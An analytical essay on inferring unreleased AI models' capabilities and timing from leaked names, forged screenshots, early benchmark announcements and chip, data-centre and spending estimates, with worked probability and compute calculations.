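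Code that a partner publishes is easier to check because a public repository normally keeps a dated record of every change. On 16 October, Microsoft merged an update into Entity Framework Core, its open-source software for working with databases. 梦瑶 reports that the update made "gpt-6.1-terra" the default judge in 18 test configurations. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, would do the programming tasks, and Terra would grade the results with medium reasoning effort and a ten-minute limit. Such specific settings suggest that Microsoft's engineers could already use Terra or expected to within days. OpenAI published Terra's system card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), ten days after the merge.

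The name also gave a rough idea of Terra's place in OpenAI's range, because GPT-5.6 Terra had been a mid-priced model. An analyst could conclude that OpenAI was about to launch a model, but probably not its best one. Outsiders could not have learned the size of the improvement from Microsoft's settings. It became public only when OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the new Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than the old one and matched GPT-6 Astra, at a tenth of Astra's price per token.

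### Data from a live service

A name in the records of a working service is stronger evidence, because it suggests the company is already running the model for customers. On 1 November a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, posted a breakdown of their account's usage by model. GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 80% and "gpt-6.2-astra" for 19.8%, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. Other users reported seeing the new name in the technical data returned with answers, and some said they had used the model directly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and programmers now request it under the leaked name.

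Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

A leaked name is least useful for estimating the unseen margin. On 1 November the best available guess about GPT-6.2 Astra's ability came from OpenAI's history. Among the ten listed OpenAI models that set company records on the ECI, the median improvement over the previous record was 2.5 points. The leak made it more likely that OpenAI had achieved its next improvement, but gave no reason to think the improvement was larger or smaller than usual.

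### Screenshots and videos

Anyone can edit a screenshot. In November 2026, an image circulated showing "Claude Saga 6" first in a ranking with 2294 points, 580 ahead of Fable 5.2. *Claude Saga 6神秘現身* (自由時報, 2026), published in the Taiwanese newspaper on 25 November, compared the image with the public ranking from Contra Labs, where professional designers judge web pages made by AI. Several scores in the image were close to the real ones, but the real leader was an anonymous model called Gestalt, with 1932 points. Anthropic's announcements and technical documentation did not mention a model called Saga. The newspaper traced the image to a post of 20 November, whose author later joked about how well spoof posts spread.

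The score alone should have raised doubts. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only 11 days before the post. If the ranking uses Arena's scale, a 580-point lead over that model means winning about 97% of direct comparisons. Gestalt's real lead was 222 points, or about 78% of comparisons.

Videos have the same weakness. In early November, developers posted 3D scenes and a block-building game that they attributed to Fable 5.5. One said the game had taken a single prompt and an hour or two. 爱范儿 pointed out that the videos came without full prompts, logs or source code, so viewers could not verify which model had made them or whether it had succeeded on the first attempt.

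### How far a sighting should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst gives a company a 30% chance of launching a model within two weeks, and the model's name then appears in a partner's public code. The analyst needs to know how much more often such names appear just before a launch than at other times. If they appear in 40% of two-week periods that end in a launch and in 5% of those that don't, a sighting is eight times as likely when a launch is near.

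Out of 100 such periods, 30 end in a launch, and 12 of these include a sighting. The other 70 include 3.5 on average. A launch therefore follows 12 out of 15.5 sightings, or 77%. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (30/70) × 8 = 3.43

probability = 3.43 / (1 + 3.43) = 77%

The starting estimate matters as much as the leak. If the company launched its flagship last week and the analyst gives another launch only a 5% chance, the same sighting raises that estimate to 30%.

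Forgery weakens the evidence. Suppose the name appears in a screenshot that nobody can check, and that forgers produce a convincing fake in 20% of two-week periods, whether or not a launch is near. The analyst would then see a real or forged sighting in 52% of the periods that end in a launch and 24% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.2, and the 30% estimate rises only to 48%.

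### Ten posts from one screenshot

Multiplying the odds by eight for each of ten posts about a leak is correct only if the posts come from ten separate sightings. People copy a screenshot that attracts attention whether or not a launch is near, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. Counting each copy as a new sighting would wrongly make a launch seem practically certain. A second sighting from an unrelated source, if it also has a ratio of 8, raises the estimate from 77% to 96%.

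The reports about GPT-6.2 Astra show how easily one sighting can look like several. On 2 November, two Chinese technology outlets covered the leak, 爱范儿 and 新智元 (in *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光*, 2026). Both relied on the same user's post and gave the same figures, 80% and 19.8%. 新智元 added that the new model had fixed a safety problem and a weakness at practical work, but a usage breakdown can't show either.

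新智元 also treated the listing of the Claude 5.5 models in Azure's catalogue and in the model list of MLflow, another software project, as proof of the models' technical limits. But 爱范儿 says MLflow's record corresponds to the LiteLLM entry and remained after LiteLLM removed that entry, so one was probably copied from the other. The LiteLLM entry was for Azure and may have come from the same source as Microsoft's catalogue. The four places where the number 5.5 appeared may therefore represent only two independent sources, Microsoft and Anthropic.

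Repeated checking helps guard against forgery. If ten people each open a web page and find the same hidden name, it is almost certainly there. Their reports remove the doubt about the screenshot, but they are still one piece of evidence about the launch date. Similarly, the Mythos report was reliable from the first day because Fortune had the files examined independently and got confirmation from the company, whereas most of the autumn leaks reached the press through posts on X.

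### Leaks without a launch

Some leaked models never go on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly cancelled in September, may be one of them. OpenAI compared its next Astra model, 6.2, with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that no 6.1 version reached customers. OpenAI may have scrapped 6.1, or trained it further and sold it as 6.2.

Codenames make such cases hard to count. In March, The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model called "Spud". OpenAI has launched nothing under that name, but four weeks later it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which may have been built on Spud. It could therefore be wrong to count Spud as either released or unreleased.

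Other rumours begin with a misreading. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. In October people found "Gemini 3.8-flash-router" in the part of Google's system that assigns requests to models, and guessed that Google was testing Gemini 4 Flash, although a router for the model already released would explain the name.

People also remember accurate leaks better. Suppose 20 names leak in a year and 8 of the models launch within a month. Articles about those launches mention the earlier leaks, so readers remember 7 of the 8. Nobody writes an article when a rumoured model fails to appear, so readers remember only 2 of the other 12. Leaks then seem to be right 7 times out of 9 (78%), when the true figure is 8 out of 20 (40%). The cases in the table have the same bias, because a leak followed by a launch is much easier to find afterwards.

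Frequent launches also make leaks look more reliable than they are. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks apart, so anyone predicting "a new OpenAI model within a month" during that period could have been right without a leak. On 2 November, according to 爱范儿, some people expected Fable 5.5 that week, some the next week and some in the middle of the month. Fable 5.2 came out the next week, and people who had guessed that timing could claim they had known. A fair test would record each leaked name on the day it appears, along with a predicted launch date, and count a miss if the model hasn't launched by then.

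## Results announced before a model can be used

Companies sometimes publish results for a model that customers can't use yet, such as a benchmark score, a contest medal or a proof. Such a result shows that some internal system, with some amount of computation and help, reached a certain level by a certain date, so the company's internal ability is at least that high under those conditions. The finished product may do worse, and the same system may be unremarkable at everything else.

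### What to find out about an early result

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | The company may later sell a smaller or differently trained one |
| How much computation per question? | Models score higher when they work longer, and customers may not be able to buy as much |
| How many attempts, and who chose the best? | Many attempts can make a rare success likely |
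| Which tools, and what human help? | Software or an expert's hints may supply part of the answer |
| Had the model trained on similar questions? | It may have learned the test instead of the skill |
| Who graded the answers? | A company may grade its own model generously |
| Which tests and failures are missing? | A few successes may come from ten tries or ten thousand |

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 11% for 6 attempts and 87% for 100. If a computer can check the answers, the company can keep an attempt that passes. Without a reliable check, someone has to pick the right answer out of a hundred, so the extra attempts help much less.

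### OpenAI's o3, announced and released

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. The released version scored far lower on the two benchmarks that had attracted the most attention:

| Benchmark | Announced, December 2024 | Released version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5%, with different amounts of computation | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
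| FrontierMath | 25% | About 10% |

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles that are easy for people but were very hard for earlier models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested both the o3 preview and the released model, so a change of grader can't explain the drop in score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the first setting would have cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

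ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the o3 preview and the released o3. The released o3 was a different model, had less computation available, could take images as input, and had extra training for chat and other products. The preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, while the released model had no direct training on them. ARC Prize had not tested a preview without that training, so its results can't show how much each difference affected the scores.

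At its high-effort setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the December scores, but ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's test of the released model to 18 April, two days after the launch. According to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a different set of problems, 180 instead of 290. If so, OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers out of 180, and Epoch AI's to about 29 out of 290. The difference is about four times the typical sampling error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI may also have used more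 computation or better software around the model. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's December chart also had a shorter bar for o3, at about 7%, and the company didn't explain what the taller one measured. The shorter bar would have been a much better predictor of the released model's score.

OpenAI also had a financial connection to the test. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for it, and Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated this clearly enough. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but most people reading the score in December didn't know about it. In June 2026 Epoch AI released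 a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so neither of the old scores is comparable with a current one.

A high FrontierMath score was also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a smaller model that customers could already use, scored close to o3's 25% when it could run Python code. Yet the writer knew of no recent International Mathematical Olympiad problem that o3-mini could solve. Readers who heard "25% on FrontierMath" in December had expected the model to do very well at the olympiad.

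### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked under the students' conditions, with 4.5 hours per session and no internet or calculator. That settles whether the model used tools, but not how much computation it used, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model during the same 4.5 hours. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's.

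Contests like this are unusually good evidence of when a model had an ability. The problems were new that month, so the models can't have trained on the solutions, and OpenAI announced its result within days. A company may publish a benchmark score months after running the test.

The medals revealed less about the models' ability. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A model would therefore have solved five whether it was slightly or much better than the public ones.

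It was also unclear how far the result applied outside mathematics. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that his team wanted methods that would work beyond mathematics, but he also described a "mad dash" to do well at this contest.

A publicly available model showed comparable ability eight months after the gold medals. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, another contest that requires full proofs. Eight months is only a rough upper limit on the delay, because an earlier public model might have done as well and the two contests aren't equally hard.

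### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which accompanied the model's limited release in April 2026, answers more of the checklist's questions than OpenAI's announcement of o3 did. Its most quoted score is 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 80.8%, which means it failed on about 96 problems, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview.

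| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best public rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software problems | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

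Anthropic ran most of these tests five times at the model's maximum effort and published the average. It used the final snapshot of the model, so the staff who got an early version in February may have had a somewhat weaker one.

The software problems come from public code, so Mythos Preview could have seen the solutions in training. Anthropic used another Claude model to flag answers that resembled the official solution too closely, then removed every problem where an answer from any of the compared models was flagged. At its main setting, this filter removed 8 to 15% of each software benchmark and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Memorisation therefore explains little of the 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. For MMMU-Pro, a test with images, Anthropic found many of the pictures in its training data and couldn't measure the effect, so it left the score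 out and, unusually, explained why.

Test conditions could change the size of the lead considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% with OpenAI's own software. When Anthropic ran a corrected version of the test with about four times as much time, the scores were 92.1% and 75.3%, which widened the lead from about 7 points to about 17.

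R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) gives a median lead of 13.1 percentage points over the best competitor on the 17 tests that Mythos Preview led. This is good evidence of a broad lead over public models. The table also compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own public model, Opus 4.6, and that gap can be very different. On the mathematics contest, Mythos Preview was 55 points ahead of Opus 4.6 but only 2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's unreleased model was far better than its public one at that kind of mathematics, but mostly because the public model was so far behind OpenAI's.

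Percentage gains are also a poor measure of the overall margin over Opus 4.6, because they range from 3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond to 55 on the olympiad. scaling01 estimates the overall margin at about 6 ECI points. Fable 5, which became publicly available in June, is at about the same general level.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and comparisons with public rivals

On 28 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index while Google was offering it only to selected users. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, ran the same tests on every model, so the score is easier to compare than a figure from Google's own announcement.

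The ranking compared Google's restricted model, Carbon, with its rivals' public ones, so first place did not mean that Google had the best model in the industry. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twelve days later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after that. Both ranked above Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than Carbon. Anthropic's staff almost certainly had Fable 5.2 on the day Carbon took the lead, and OpenAI's staff probably had GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos Preview's 17 wins likewise do not show that it was the best model in the industry, since OpenAI and Google had unreleased models in April too.

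Scores can also change soon after a company publishes them. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. On one test, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. For two days, several figures in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had one model's name where the other's belonged. Scores copied on launch day are worth checking again a week later.

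### What the denominator adds

OpenAI started publishing mathematical results from Astra before launching it. By 1 August, it had announced ten new results from an internal version, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. This could be the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) read it as an upper limit for each, which would allow a total of up to roughly $20,000.

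Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't reported how many problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but it gave no number. Ten results from 20 problems would be a success rate of 50%, and ten from 2,000 would be 0.5%. The proofs would be equally correct either way, but a model with the higher rate would be far more useful to a mathematician with one particular problem to solve.

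In October OpenAI supplied this number for its next collection, the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems that the company had given the model. If each group represents one problem solved or advanced, the success rate is:

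372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

Some of the 722 manuscripts address the same problem, so dividing 722 by 4,000 would overstate the rate, at 18%. If "about 4,000" means 3,500 to 4,500, the rate is between 8% and 11%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, Retraction Watch reported. Even if each was the only manuscript in its group, the rate would still be 9.2%.

Counting the failures also raises the estimate of computation per success. If the failures took as long as the successes, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation each, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in all, or 32 hours per success. A customer who brings a single problem of this kind should expect to pay for the three hours and, nine times out of ten, get no result.

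*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This makes the 9% more informative about the model itself, because staff supplied little guidance. OpenAI's staff were more involved earlier in the year, when an internal model attempted the ten unpublished problems of First Proof. OpenAI said that they suggested some retries and chose the best of a few attempts. The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The number of First Proof problems was known from the start, but ten is so few that five successes are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

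A rate of 9% on 4,000 problems is much more precise, but it still doesn't show how much better the unreleased model is than public ones. OpenAI chose the problems, and a list with more easy ones would have produced a higher rate. Nobody has published a public model's rate on the same list. GPT-6 Astra, released a month earlier, might have solved 8% of the problems, which would make the unreleased model barely better, or 1%, which would make it far better.

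Epoch AI has since built a test that avoids both problems. The test uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and by default allows each AI system $300 per problem. Every failure counts, and a company could report an internal model's score next to a public model's under the same conditions. However, the test requires proofs that a computer can check, so a model could find the right argument and still fail because it couldn't write the argument in that form.

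### The Riemann proof

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove it but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis predicts where all the important zeros of a certain function lie (a zero is an input for which the function equals zero). Mathematicians had proved the prediction for at least 41.6% of these zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

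Alpöge announced a full proof 102 days later. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

The proof is better evidence about a model than any benchmark score in two ways. Claude can't have memorised the solution, because none existed, and a lenient grader can't have inflated the result, because a computer checks each step. The checklist's other questions remain open. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which research version of the model Alpöge used, how much computation the proof took, how many attempts failed or how much of the strategy was his.

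These unknowns affect any estimate of the unseen margin. Between August and November, Anthropic may have trained a much better model or spent far more computation on a similar one, or Alpöge may have found a better way to direct the model. Only the first would mean that the model itself had improved greatly. The proof's length doesn't show which of these happened. If a page holds 1,000 tokens, writing out the final version once would cost about $12,500 at Fable 5's launch price, so most of the expense would have been in the search for the proof, and Anthropic has published no figure for that search.

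The proof also can't be used to rank Anthropic against its competitors. OpenAI had announced in September that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. The two announcements came about two months apart, and the companies have different internal models, budgets and mathematicians. Neither company has shown how its model would do on the other's problem.

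### A lead in mathematics or a general lead

Companies choose mathematics for early announcements partly because proofs are easy to check, so these results are much weaker evidence of skills such as managing a long project or judging which experiment to run. OpenAI announced Astra's ten results about a month before releasing the model, which makes Astra the best test so far of how well such results predict a model's general ability.

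Astra's first ECI score was only 1 point above the trend line through OpenAI's earlier records, and its lead was in mathematics, not software engineering. The August results had correctly pointed to the lead in mathematics, but anyone who inferred an equally large general improvement from ten advances on decade-old problems would have overestimated the model.

An analyst can raise the estimate for mathematics considerably based on the Riemann proof and the 722 manuscripts. The general estimate should move by only a point or two until the same model has results in other fields, especially ones where the company's public models have been weak. Mythos Preview's early results were better evidence of a general lead because they covered software, science, mathematics and computer use.

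## Chips, data centres and spending

A company can't easily hide the buildings, electricity and chips it needs to train a model, even if it doesn't publish the model's scores. Outsiders can estimate how many chips the company has, and from that the largest training run it could be carrying out in private.

### From chips to a training run

Analysts measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it, counted in FLOP (short for floating-point operations). It is the product of four quantities:

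training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a company uses 100,000 such chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, and achieves 40% of the peak:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

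An outsider who counted the chips correctly still wouldn't know how many of them worked on that run:

| Share of the chips given to the run | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 80% | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 40% is also a guess and may be too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing answers. For the same hardware, the estimate varies more than tenfold, from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the run uses a fifth of the chips at 15% of peak to almost 3 × 10^26 if it uses all of them at 35%.

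The example run takes 216 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, it would cost between $324 million and $648 million.

### Counting chips from outside

Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study the images alongside building permits and company statements. They use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from these details.

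The cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the images, because more cooling means more heat and therefore more electricity going into chips. AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery to remove it has to sit outside the building or on its roof. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's team identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and, where it can, the fans on each one.

Competitors can also see a new data centre long before anyone can train a model there, because construction is slow. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the database.

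It is harder to tell who will use the site, and for what. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Even when one of them does use a site, the chips can run experiments, train a model or serve customers, and the building looks the same from above. Outsiders also can't easily check how Epoch AI interprets the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain the image analysis in detail, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its competing data-centre model privately.

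Power figures then have to become chip counts. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total power over several years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. The last column divides one by the other:

| End of year | OpenAI's power | H100-equivalents | Power for each |
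|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years while its power grew less than tenfold. An analyst who had kept using the 2023 ratio of computing capacity to power would have put OpenAI at about 980,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate. Outsiders don't know exactly which chips OpenAI rents, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that each year's additions resemble the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year, with some allowance for installation time.

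The estimates for other companies are rougher:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

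Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their intervals are wide because outsiders don't know how many of those chips go to the companies' AI laboratories and how many are kept for cloud customers and other products. The whole table is also nearly a year old, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles every nine months.

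### Contracts and company accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so little of what they spend on computing appears as capital spending, where big equipment purchases are usually recorded. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. That figure came from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter alone, more than ten times its capital spending for the whole half-year.

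Suppliers sometimes disclose rental contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that SpaceX's prospectus names a deal with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres. Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon are larger, but those companies' filings include them only in bigger totals, so an analyst who added up the named contracts would miss the largest ones.

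Announced contracts can also be a poor guide to how much capacity a company has today. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That is more than twice the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but "up to" and "over ten years" don't specify how much Anthropic can use in any given month.

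The totals in the prospectus have the same problem. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $542 billion to $567 billion of future commitments, some of which don't start until 2028 or later. Tully adds up seven contracts and gets $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. A week later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took from the amended filing a figure of $895.4 billion that includes some spending on things other than compute. These totals are better evidence of what Anthropic expects to be able to train around 2030 than of the chips it had when it filed.

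The quarterly bill is more useful because it covers hardware the company was already paying for. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 77% more than in the second. The number of chips probably grew by less than 77%, because about $5 billion of the bill was for short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted by Nolan.

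If short-term capacity costs 1.5 times as much as capacity under a long contract (an invented figure), the $5 billion buys only as much hardware as $3.3 billion would at long-contract prices. The whole bill is then equivalent to $8.2 billion at those prices. If Anthropic also bought no short-term capacity in the second quarter, the increase in hardware is 47% rather than 77%.

Turning the bill into a number of chips adds more uncertainty. For $9.9 billion, a company could rent about 1.5 million H100s for the whole quarter at $3.00 an hour each, or about 3 million at $1.50. That range is only a rough guide, because Anthropic uses a mixture of chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, all at prices it negotiated privately.

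These errors matter less over longer periods. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares its growth rate with OpenAI's 3x a year. Even without exact chip prices, observers can tell that Anthropic can now train much larger models than it could in 2023.

But the accounts are nearly useless for spotting a single training run. The 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in the first example would cost 3 to 7% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, and the company could easily have spent that much on serving increased customer use.

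### What the chips are doing

Developers use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and do the final training of models. How they divide the chips among these uses is the hardest thing for outsiders to estimate.

In Epoch AI's latest breakdown, which covers 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing capacity for research and half to serve customers. Research had a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. "Training" in such reports usually includes experiments, so the figure doesn't show how much went into any finished model.

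Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final training of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. They worked out the training compute of each released model, converted it to dollars and divided by the research budget, allowing three months between the spending and the release. The same method gave about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had published their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

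These are shares of spending. The released models' share of computing operations was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does.

OpenAI spent the other 90% of its research budget on trial runs, generating training data, basic research and models it never released. That 90% would include spending on a large internal model as well as on failed experiments. The estimate can't distinguish between the two because it starts from the models OpenAI released.

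The effect on an estimate is large. Suppose OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 ran for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, with half of it reserved for research, and the 2024 share for final training (9.6%) still applied:

| What OpenAI gives to one run | H100-equivalents | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip it has | 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Every research chip | 872,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
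| A year's final training, all in one run | 339,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The same amount, spread evenly over the year | 84,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The largest figure is about 21 times the smallest. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's chips is less than twice the lower end, so better satellite images would do little to narrow that 21-fold range.

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their chips among different uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a disclosure every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, with separate figures for serving customers, safeguards, research that makes models more capable, other research and idle chips. They admit that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. Some answers to customers also become training data, so the same chips can serve a customer and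 help train the next model.

### What hardware can rule out

An outsider can set an upper limit on a hidden training run without knowing how the company divides its chips among uses, because the run can't use more chips than the company has. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. If it had stopped serving customers and put every chip into one run at 40% of peak performance, it would have reached 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 281 days. Anyone who heard a rumour in early 2024 that OpenAI had just finished such a run could have dismissed it.

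The limit is much looser now. By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done the same run in 17 days with all its chips, or in a little over a month with the half it uses for research. Epoch AI calculates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. It is no longer possible to rule out even one hidden model of that size at any company in the table.

If a training run needed a particular data centre, the site's construction dates can limit how early the run could have begun. Suppose satellite images show a new 150-megawatt data centre starting up on 1 June. It holds about 136,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each, which could deliver roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A model that needed all of that compute for pretraining wouldn't finish pretraining before 30 August. Further training and safety tests would follow, so customers would be unlikely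 to see the model before autumn.

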